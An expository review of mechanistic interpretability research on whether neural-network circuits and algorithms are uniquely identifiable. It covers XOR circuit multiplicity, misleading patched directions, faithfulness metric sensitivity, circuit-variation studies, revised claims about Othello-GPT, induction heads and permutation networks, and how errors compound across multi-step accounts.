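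Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, as in the example above, and found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also searched in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including more than one for each algorithm, so this stricter test did not rule out either algorithm or give either one a unique location.

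These totals overstate the number of different accounts. Two circuits count as different if they differ by even one connection, so some of the 85 may be the same mechanism with an extra neuron attached. The researchers did exclude readings that only swapped the labels 0 and 1. The finding that two different algorithms passed the same causal test is harder to dismiss.

The problem got worse in larger networks. When the researchers trained networks on various logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and groups of neurons rose from 8 to about 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the reduction levelled off after four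 gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that performed those layers' function.

Méloux and colleagues found that looking for the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. They acknowledge that their networks were tiny and very different from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should explain why.

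### When the match between algorithm and network is too easy

In the XOR example, each step of the algorithm corresponded to one neuron. In a language model, a step may correspond to a direction or to a more complicated function of a layer's activations. The rule that connects the algorithm's steps to the activations is called an alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that if the map can be any function, the test becomes trivial, because almost any algorithm can then be aligned with any network.

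This could happen if a researcher used a lookup table. For every combination of values that the algorithm's steps could take, the researcher would look for activations that make the network produce the algorithm's output and record them in the table. Replacing the layer's activations with the table's entries would then always succeed. The layer would only have to keep different inputs distinct, because the table would contain the rest of the algorithm.

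A successful alignment is therefore evidence only if the researcher restricts the map, for instance to single neurons or to directions. The restriction is an auxiliary assumption about how networks represent things, and the alignment test cannot justify it. The restriction may also be too weak. Méloux and colleagues gave each step a separate group of neurons and still found 159 perfect matches.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that even a single direction can pass the test for the wrong reason. To patch a direction v from sentence A into sentence B, a researcher measures the activation along v in each sentence, p_A and p_B, and adds (p_A − p_B)v to the layer's activations in B, leaving the rest of the layer unchanged.

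Suppose a layer has two dimensions, x and y. The value of x differs between the sentences, but later parts of the network ignore it. Later parts would respond to y, but y is 0 in both sentences. Makelov and colleagues call x "disconnected" and y "dormant". If sentence A has the activations (1, 0) and sentence B has (−1, 0), patching from A into B gives these results:

| Part patched | Activations in B afterwards | Effect on the output |
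|---|---|---|
| x alone | (1, 0) | None |
| y alone | (−1, 0) | None |
| The whole layer | (1, 0) | None |
| The diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | The output changes |

Along the diagonal, the activation is 1/√2 in sentence A and −1/√2 in sentence B, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). The difference in x has changed y to a value it had in neither sentence. Before the patch, the network was not using the diagonal to carry the information that distinguishes the sentences and control the output, although the diagonal seems to do both.

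Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small on the task with two names, using a program that searches for a direction that has the desired effect when patched. The direction appeared to encode the positions of the names, but it was in a layer of neurons that, according to Wang and colleagues, contributes almost nothing to the circuit. Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions could also explain why researchers can sometimes edit a fact by changing weights in a part of the model that does not store it.

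One can also describe such a layer as containing two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but consider it implausible as a general account. Their results suggest that, on this account, nearly every layer of neurons between two components that pass a feature along would contain such a pair.

Wu and colleagues, who had used this kind of search, replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group argued, among other things, that researchers can still use the directions it finds to predict and control the model's behaviour. This is a good defence of the claim that changing the activation along the direction changes the answer in a particular way, but it does not support the claim that the model stores the names' positions there when nobody intervenes.

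Makelov and colleagues did not conclude that researchers should stop patching directions. On the same task, they found another direction for the positions of the names and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They knew where to look because of earlier work on the circuit, and having a fairly good account of the surrounding components helped them distinguish the genuine direction from the misleading one.

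### Two studies of circuit tests in 2024

A language model has too many possible circuits to enumerate. Two studies in 2024 instead examined how conclusive the existing tests of a published circuit could be.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that a circuit's faithfulness score depended heavily on details of the ablation. No two of the seven earlier papers it compared used the same method. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as connections between components at particular positions in the sentence, but got their score of 87 per cent by ablating whole components. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Replacing activations with their values on another input gave lower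 scores than replacing them with averages.

The circuit's score even depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model's gap between the right and wrong names is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's gap is 2 on both. Dividing the average gaps gives 2/2.5, or 80 per cent. Averaging the two percentages, 50 and 200, gives 125 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores. The scores also varied widely between sentences, so a circuit could match the model on average but be far from it on many individual examples.

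Some of these differences arise because the tests measure different things. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network that was compiled from a program, so its correct circuit is known. At each position in a text, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The circuit therefore does not need this connection if ablation means replacing the activation with its value on another input, which changes nothing, but does need it if ablation means setting the activation to zero, which destroys the information. Earlier researchers had used one kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and the other to search for it, and their search algorithms had seemed to fail. All three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly when the same kind of ablation was used for both.

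Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a task is undefined until the researcher specifies the ablation and the metric. Finding different circuits under different specifications is fairly harmless, because the researcher is asking a different question each time and the results don't conflict. The circuits for XOR all met the same standard, so they do conflict.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested six published circuits against a strict ideal. The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outscore each other on any input. Once the circuit is removed, the performance of the rest of the model should be statistically independent of the full model's. The circuit should also contain no unnecessary connections, which the researchers checked by comparing each connection with randomly added ones.

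Two circuits in compiled networks passed all three tests. The GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects failed all three, but it was still significantly more faithful than random circuits 90 per cent of the size of the whole model. The researchers could remove about a fifth of its connections without much loss of faithfulness. They could remove about half from another GPT-2 circuit, which completes a range of years with a later year. A trimmed circuit that performs as well as the original is an alternative to it, though a closely related one.

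### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Trimming only shows that a circuit may have unnecessary parts. A more serious rival would be another circuit that does the same task but shares few connections with the first. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found many such circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task they used, each input contained a series of unrelated words, part of which was later repeated, and the model had to supply the word that had come next the first time.

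The researchers kept the task the same and varied how common the words were. They extracted three circuits for each of four word-frequency bands and a control mixture, using a fresh sample of words each time. This gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in all. Their search algorithm went through a model's connections and removed each one whose ablation kept the change in the output below a threshold.

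In all five models, circuits for the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands, and in the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared on average only 38.5 per cent of their combined connections, compared with 36.6 per cent for two circuits for different bands. Taken alone, these results might have led a researcher to conclude that the model has separate machinery for rare words.

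To test this, Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found for only one band. If these extra connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly with words from that band. But they improved accuracy on the other conditions 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band. Almost none appeared in all three extractions for their own band, which suggests that the search had largely found them by chance.

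The connections common to all five conditions recovered 71 per cent of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and only 14 per cent in the largest. But the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. An OR circuit would behave similarly, because the algorithm can remove whichever route it tests first and must then keep the other. Small differences in the data can change which route it keeps, so a connection that most circuits include may still be missing from one or two.

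The researchers also checked that their tests could detect real specialisation. They trained small networks on a task with two rules, and the first token of the prompt indicated which to use. The network had to copy from the prompt under one rule and answer from a memorised table under the other. In six networks, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules shared 21 per cent of their connections, compared with 79 per cent for repeated extractions under the same rule. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

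This control makes the main finding much more convincing, because the same tests could have produced the opposite result. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found different circuits that worked across frequency bands, although the circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger. The conclusion covers only connections between whole attention heads and layers of neurons. If two bands used the same connection to carry different features, the study would not have detected it.

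### Thousands of defensible analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author preprint, reaches a less reassuring conclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how the systems work. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file compatible accounts if they used the same tool on the same model with different but reasonable settings.

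Mahale varied seven choices in the search for a circuit that performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, including how to score the connections, what to replace an activation with, and how to measure a circuit's performance. Every option came from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit that met the required threshold. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mainly used and how many components it involved.

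If two of these analyses are picked at random, their statements differ 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 per cent) was that the circuit was in early layers and involved many components. The next (28.5 per cent) was that it was in late layers and involved few. Some of the disagreement was about size, which depended on the threshold. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections and left size out of the statement, the rate of disagreement fell to about 27 per cent.

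That is still a lot of disagreement about where a mechanism is, but "early" and "late" may not be competing accounts of this task. In the circuit Wang and colleagues described, the heads work in sequence, ending with the name movers. A very small circuit might include only one part of that sequence, and the rule would then place the mechanism in that part's layers.

The statements were also not arbitrary, since those from the discovered circuits disagreed 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 42.3 per cent for random circuits of the same size (here with the number of components included). But between 500 and 2,000 connections, the random circuits gave more stable statements, because a random circuit that large touches almost every component and so nearly always produces the same statement. This comparison measures only the stability of the statements, not whether the discovered circuits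 performed the task better.

Mahale also compared which sentences the circuits got right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of sentences. Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale takes this to show that the circuits are not different versions of one mechanism, as Makou and colleagues had concluded about theirs.

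### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying a word from earlier in the text | Identifying the indirect object |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of words | Seven choices of method |
| How connections were selected | Mostly by ablating each in turn | By estimating their importance from gradients |
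| Main evidence about function | Whether connections found in one condition help in others | Whether circuits are right on the same sentences |

The first three rows may explain much of the difference. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the data. Mahale also varied the data, by drawing different samples of sentences, but this hardly changed the rate of disagreement. The choice of performance metric affected the rate most, but the rate was still 59.4 per cent with the metric fixed. Both sets of results are therefore consistent with circuits varying harmlessly with the sample but differing more seriously with the method.

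Another likely reason is that many of Mahale's circuits did not perform the task well. About a third had only ten connections, out of 32,491 in the model. Average accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 per cent depending on circuit size, and guessing between the two names would give about 50 per cent. Circuits with near-chance accuracy will not be right on the same sentences, whatever the model does. Makou and colleagues also tried a gradient-based method. In their four larger models, its circuits recovered 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, while ablation-based circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 per cent.

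Weak circuits cannot fully explain the low kappa, because it stayed below 0.05 even at the circuit sizes with the highest accuracy. But kappa can be low even when accurate circuits mostly agree. If two circuits are each right on 95 out of 100 sentences and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 90 sentences, but kappa will be about 0.

The same arithmetic weakens one of the arguments for a single mechanism. Makou and colleagues report that, in the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. The circuits' average accuracy was between 88 and 96 per cent. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79 per cent, of examples at the lower accuracy and 92 per cent at the higher. The reported agreement is therefore about what unrelated errors would produce. The shared core, and the finding that connections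 from one band helped with the others, are better evidence for a single mechanism.

Nobody has yet run these better tests on Mahale's circuits. A researcher could select the circuits that reach, say, 90 per cent accuracy, find the connections that most of them include, and test how well those connections perform alone. If they recovered most of the accuracy, the statements would differ mainly because each method had kept different redundant or unnecessary parts. If not, GPT-2 might really contain several mechanisms for the task.

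### A sufficient circuit or the circuit

A second circuit does not threaten every claim that a researcher might make about the first:

| Claim | Does a second, different circuit that also works refute it? |
|---|---|
| This circuit is sufficient for the task | No |
| Removing this whole circuit stops the model doing the task | No |
| Every sufficient circuit includes this connection | Yes, if the second circuit lacks the connection |
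| This is the circuit for the task | Yes, unless the two differ only in unnecessary parts |

The claim that a circuit is sufficient is about that circuit alone, and a faithfulness test can support it if the researcher states the kind of ablation, the inputs and how close a match they require. Makou and colleagues add that the result also depends on what counts as running the circuit alone. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections that are not in the circuit. In their largest model, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points, so most of the accuracy came from the extra connections.

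A circuit isn't necessarily unique just because it is sufficient and the model fails without it. When Makou and colleagues removed any one of their 75 circuits, the model's accuracy fell to less than half a per cent, even though many of the circuits had less than half of their combined connections in common. Suppose a model needs a component C together with either X or Y. The circuits C + X and C + Y are both sufficient, and removing either one disables the model because it removes C. C is necessary, but X is not, because Y can take its place.

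"This is the circuit" implies that there is no other, so supporting the claim requires a search for alternatives. Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit at least three times and keeping the connections that most of the extractions include. Mahale proposes that analysts list the settings they could reasonably have used and report what share of them leads to the same statement. For GPT-2, 41 per cent of the settings led to the most common statement, short of the 80 per cent that Mahale set as the most lenient standard.

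How much it matters that more than one circuit fits the evidence depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if people only want to use it to predict or control a network. A sufficient circuit can show that a model could be copying names by a particular method. Someone who wants to stop a model from doing something also needs to know whether other circuits can produce the same behavior, because blocking one would have no effect while another remained.

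## What happened when published claims were revised?

When a claim about part of a network turns out to be wrong, researchers may be able to correct it and keep the rest of their account, or they may have to give up the whole account. Four disputes are documented well enough to compare. They show different possible outcomes, but four cases chosen for their variety cannot show how often each outcome occurs.

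### A new role for one attention head

In the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues found attention heads that lower the score of the correct name, and called them negative name movers. In a sentence that should end with "Mary", such a head attends to "Mary" and makes the model less likely to predict it. Wang and colleagues based this description only on sentences of this kind, where the behavior looks like a defect.

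*Copy Suppression* examines one of these heads, L10H7, on ordinary web text and describes a more general role. When earlier layers predict that a word already in the text will come next, the head attends to the earlier occurrence of that word and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict a second "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. In the indirect-object task, the name movers copy a word that happens to be the right answer, and L10H7 suppresses it.

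The researchers first sampled from the 5 per cent of predictions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of its total benefit to the model. Of the sampled predictions, 80 per cent fitted the three steps. The researchers then used the head's weights to calculate what it would do with each token in GPT-2's vocabulary. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, if the head attended to the token, that token would be among the ten whose scores it lowered most. For 95.7 per cent, if the model was predicting the token, the head would attend to that token more than to any other. These calculations do not depend on a choice of text, but they assume simplified inputs, in which each position carries information about only one token.

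Finally, the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predicted probabilities moved. The probabilities moved 23.1 per cent as far as they did when the researchers removed the head's whole direct effect on the output, so copy suppression accounts for 76.9 per cent of that effect. Because of the remaining 23.1 per cent, the result does not support a claim that copy suppression is all the head does. The test kept the head's real attention to the words it suppressed, so it did not check any account of when the head attends strongly. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say exactly when or how much the head suppresses.

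The circuit hardly changed. The head still lowers the right name's score, and the name movers still copy the name. However, the new description also replaced a second label. Other researchers had found "anti-induction" heads, which lower the score of the token that followed the same words earlier in a text. L10H7 ranks highest in GPT-2 small on measures of both behaviours, so the two labels, each from a narrow task, probably describe one mechanism.

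The revision also explained part of how the model compensates for missing name movers. Without them, the negative heads have less to suppress, which accounts for 39 per cent of the repair. The backup heads work differently, so their description did not need to change.

The new claim, that the head suppresses what earlier layers predict, refers to other components. To test it, the researchers had to estimate those predictions, which they did by applying the model's final step to its intermediate activations. They did not need to know how the earlier layers produce the predictions.

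### "Black or white" and "mine or yours"

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The training data included no description of the board, but the researchers concluded that the network keeps track of it.

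Their evidence came from probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A linear probe identified whether each square was black, white or empty with at most 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 62 per cent for always guessing the square's most common state at that point in the game. A nonlinear probe reached 98.7 per cent. When the researchers used it to edit the activations, the network's moves changed to fit the altered board. They concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly and uses this representation to choose moves.

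Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the same network but labelled the discs of the player about to move "mine" and the opponent's "yours", instead of using "black" and "white". With these labels, a linear probe was up to 99.6 per cent accurate.

The original probe failed because of how the two sets of labels are related. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then the product of the two, with 1 for black and −1 for white:

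| About to move | Owner of the disc | m | t | m × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player about to move | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
| Black | Opponent | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Player about to move | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of m and t plus a constant. Both m and t average 0 over the two black rows and over the two white rows, so any such sum has the same average for black discs as for white ones. It therefore cannot be above a threshold for both black rows and below it for both white rows. A nonlinear probe can separate the colours by multiplying m by t. The linear probe's failure was thus evidence about the labels, which the original researchers had taken for granted, not about whether the network stores the board linearly.

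The revision changed the description of discs on every square at once, because all the descriptions used the same two colours. A researcher could still have discovered the mistake by probing a single square with the new labels. The claims about empty squares did not have to change, since an empty square is empty for both players.

The broader claim that the network represents the board and uses that representation also survived, with stronger support. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc in the network's representation by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. The network's predicted moves then averaged 0.10 errors for the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the change and 0.12 with the older, more complicated editing method. They also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. Such a head switches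 between Black's moves and White's at every turn, which makes more sense if the network keeps track of "mine" and "yours".

The revised account is also incomplete. Late in the game, the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its board representation becomes correct. It may have a simpler way to find moves when few squares are empty, although editing its board representation still changes its moves at that stage. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the input claim held in a one-layer network but the use claim did not. A linear probe could read the board from the network's activations, but the network did not use this information to choose moves, although a four-layer network did.

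### Induction heads and function vectors

Given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a language model can continue with "slow". It picks up the task from the examples without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads play a major role in this ability, even in large models. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it. This can continue a repeated sequence, but the paper's claim covered more than literal copying.

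Part of the evidence was that small models became better at using context at about the time induction heads appeared in training, and became worse at it when the researchers ablated these heads. The paper measured this by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) proposed another mechanism. Some attention heads produce an output that stands for the task, such as "give the opposite". When researchers average this output over many prompts for a task and add it to a run without examples, the model performs the task. Only some of the heads with the largest effects were induction heads.

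Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two explanations in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by giving every head in 12 language models two scores. The induction score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the token an induction head should copy, measured on repeated random sequences. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

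The top 2 per cent of heads by induction score were mostly different from the top 2 per cent by function-vector score, and in seven models the two groups shared no heads. But the scores were correlated, and a top head on one typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. An experiment that ablates many induction heads may therefore also remove heads that carry function vectors, and earlier researchers had not controlled for this.

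Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and also did the reverse. They gave each model 10 worked examples of a task and tested it on a new item. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads did about as much harm as removing random heads, while removing the function-vector heads did much more. They also repeated the older measurement, which compares the model's loss at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew.

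The term "in-context learning" had been used for both predicting later text from earlier text and learning a task from examples. For example, if a long news story mentions a politician with an unusual surname, a model can predict later mentions better by copying the surname. This improves its score at the 500th token, but the model has not learned a task from examples. The evidence still supported the claim that induction heads help a model use a long text, but not the claim that they are the main source of learning from examples, at least in the larger models.

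The description of what an induction head does to a repeated sequence stayed the same, but researchers had to reconsider what heads do during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start as induction heads and later lose that behaviour, and they found none that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction may help a model learn the more complicated function-vector mechanism, which could explain why induction heads seemed so important early in training.

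Their method cannot determine how to credit a head that is high on both scores. Leaving such a head in place shows that the other induction heads are not needed, but not which of its two behaviours the model relies on. Later evidence favours the view that the two kinds of head do different jobs over the view that only one kind matters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that, in three models, removing function-vector heads harmed learning from examples more than removing induction heads did. In two of those models, which had gained layers during training or reused some of their layers, induction heads mattered more for predicting tokens late in a text.

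Induction heads can also be essential for tasks that suit them. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced predictions of artificial token sequences to chance, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. But copying also depends on other components. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the layer of neurons next to the strongest induction head reduced a small model's copying at least as much as removing the head itself.

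The two kinds of head also do not cover everything. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "2 + 2 = 5". It found heads that contribute to a "+1" function, and none of them were among the function-vector heads.

### Two algorithms for multiplying permutations

The dispute about permutations concerned a network's entire algorithm. A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, and the product ab of two permutations is the result of applying b and then a. The network receives two of the 120 permutations of five objects and must output their product. It has one layer of neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, then outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

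In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network multiplies matrices. For example, if three cards sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each of their six permutations rotates the triangle, reflects it or leaves it in place. A 2 × 2 matrix ρ(a) describes each permutation a. Multiplying the matrices for two permutations gives the matrix for their combination, or ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Mathematicians call such a system of matrices a representation, and call it irreducible if it does not break down into smaller representations.

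According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and compares the result with every possible answer c. The score for c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged and has a trace of 2. Otherwise the product is a reflection, with a trace of 0, or a rotation by a third of a turn, with a trace of −1, so the right answer always gets the highest score.

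Several kinds of evidence supported the original account, which described a network that combined permutations of five objects. Two irreducible representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. One represents each permutation as a 4 × 4 matrix, and the other records only whether a permutation takes an odd or even number of swaps. Ablating the part of the neurons' activations that matched ρ(ab), the 4 × 4 matrix for the combined permutation ab, made the network do worse than guessing. But the account did not fully explain how neurons that only add up their inputs and replace negative results with zero could multiply matrices. In the neurons that used the 4 × 4 matrices, only 11 per cent of the variation in activations matched ρ(ab), and 12 per cent matched nothing in the account.

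Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and found a different algorithm. With three cards, suppose a neuron helps to determine whether ab sends card 1 to place 3. Two facts settle this: the place to which b sends card 1, and the place from which a fills place 3. If they are the same place, ab sends card 1 to place 3. Give places 1, 2 and 3 the values 1, 0 and −1, and subtract the value for b from the value for a:

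| | b sends card 1 to place 1 | b sends it to place 2 | b sends it to place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fills place 3 from place 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a fills place 3 from place 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| a fills place 3 from place 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The result is 0 exactly when ab sends card 1 to place 3. If the neuron fires, the network can rule out the two permutations that do this. The neuron outputs zero for negative sums, so it misses three of the six cases in which the network could have ruled them out. A second neuron with the signs reversed would catch those three. With neurons for every card and place, the network can identify the product without multiplying any matrices.

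The algorithm takes its name from cosets. The two permutations that leave card 1 where it is form a subgroup, because combining them never moves card 1. Following each with the same permutation gives a coset, here the two permutations that send card 1 to a particular place. The neuron's sum depends only on which cosets a and b belong to.

Stander and colleagues tested 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on permutations of six. For more than 99 per cent of the neurons, the inputs varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall. They also replaced every neuron's output with the absolute value of its summed input, which would let one neuron do what otherwise takes two. After this change, the networks made no mistakes and their loss fell, as the coset account predicts.

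"Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets" argued that most of the earlier evidence also fitted its own account, in which the network uses cosets. Any quantity that depends only on cosets is built from a limited set of irreducible representations, so a network that uses cosets will have weights that look like representations. The paper found no evidence that the neurons multiplied matrices, except for the one-dimensional representation that records whether a permutation is odd or even.

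In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024; not the team that replied to Makelov and colleagues) found that both earlier teams had described the individual neurons correctly. When the triangle of cards stands on one of its sides, the horizontal positions of its corners, measured from the centre and suitably scaled, are 1, 0 and −1, the same values as in the table. The neuron's inputs therefore come from the matrices that move the triangle's corners, as Chughtai and colleagues had said, but they depend only on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had said. Wu and colleagues proved that any input with both properties must have this form.

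They could then explain how the neurons work together. The three-card version has nine neurons, one for each combination of a card and a place. When a neuron fires, it lowers the scores of two specific answers by its activation and raises the other four by half that amount. The nine contributions add up to a score of 2 for the right answer, 0.5 for two of the wrong answers, and −1 for the other three. The network needs neither a matrix product nor a second set of neurons with reversed signs.

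This account also explained why the networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned one system of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size, a question their paper had left open. The smallest set of points that the first system rearranges has 5 points, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. For the second, the smallest set has 10 points, so the circuit needs 100 neurons. However, this explains only which representations are common. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still find out which ones a particular network uses only after training it.

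To check the new account, Wu and colleagues used it to write a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without running it on every input. The program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks for five objects. The program they based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any network. They caution that this is only weak evidence against the coset account, because they may have translated it into a program badly.

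They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm, and the effects were in the same direction. By Mayo's standard, the interventions were not a severe test of that algorithm, even though its predictions had come true.

The new program also guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. Many of these lacked some of the neurons the account requires, or had neurons that measured the corners along different lines. Yet the neurons in every network the researchers examined fitted both earlier descriptions. Those descriptions could be tested one neuron at a time, but an account of how the network finds the product had to cover all the neurons together.

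### Three kinds of revision

Hu and colleagues offer a way to see what went wrong in each case. They set out principles for moving from an observation about a network to a claim about its mechanism. Besides treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis, researchers should check how far a result depends on the way they measured it. They should distinguish information that a network contains from information it uses, a component that matters from what that component does, and the roles of the parts from the way the parts are organised. Finally, they should look for what stays the same across conditions and then reconsider their original choice of unit. Each of the four original claims skipped a step in this process:

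| Original claim | What researchers revised | Missing step |
|---|---|---|
| Certain heads exist to oppose the right name | The role of a component | From mattering to a particular role |
| Othello-GPT stores colours nonlinearly | A concept | Checking how the result depended on the labels |
| Induction heads are the main source of in-context learning | A concept and the choice of unit | Checking the measure and comparing other heads |
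| The network multiplies matrices | The algorithm | From the roles of neurons to their organisation |

The revision was confined to the negative name movers. An ablation had shown that the heads mattered, but several roles could have produced the same effect. Hu and colleagues give a similar example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its singing, but the song recovers after permanent damage to that region. The immediate effect occurred partly because silencing the region disturbed other regions, so it did not show what the region itself does.

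In these cases, how many other claims a correction affected depended less on the size of the original claim than on what it shared with them. Correcting the small claim "this disc is black" changed the description of every disc, because all the descriptions used the same concept. Replacing the algorithm for permutations was a much larger change, but the descriptions of the neurons did not change because they did not depend on how the neurons were supposed to work together.

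Hu and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be more stable at a higher level, citing research in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent while the components that carried it out changed. In the dispute over permutations, however, the lower-level claims lasted longer. This doesn't contradict the research they cite, which is about what different networks have in common rather than which claims survive criticism. But it does mean that researchers can't assume a more abstract claim is more likely to last.

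The principles include no rule for when to stop revising. Wu and colleagues' account fits only about half of the networks they trained, and they suspect that some of the others approximate the sum over pairs of corners by a different method. If so, the complete set of pairs may be the wrong unit for explaining those networks.

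## Can separately tested claims add up to an account of the whole model?

Olah and colleagues hoped researchers could break statements about a network's behaviour down into statements about its circuits. For this to work, true descriptions of the circuits would have to combine into a true description of the behaviour. But researchers usually test the description of one part on activations from the real network. In an account of the whole model, each description has to work on inputs that the other descriptions predict, and those predictions may be slightly wrong.

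### Ten steps, each right 95 per cent of the time

Suppose an account of a model has ten steps, the description of each step is right for 95 per cent of inputs, and a mistake at any step makes the final answer wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the whole account is right for 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of inputs. For the whole account to be right for 95 per cent of inputs, each description would have to be right for about 99.5 per cent of them.

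Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also work out the worst case. As long as the account has made no mistake so far, the next description receives the same input as it did when researchers tested it, so it fails on at most 5 per cent of all inputs. Each step can therefore spoil at most another 5 per cent, and ten steps leave at least half of the inputs right. At the other extreme, the same few difficult inputs might cause every mistake:

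| Number of steps | Mistakes never fall on the same input | Mistakes are independent | Mistakes all fall on the same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

A researcher who knows only how often each description fails can't tell which column applies. The account could also do better than any of the columns suggests, because a later step may not be affected by an earlier mistake.

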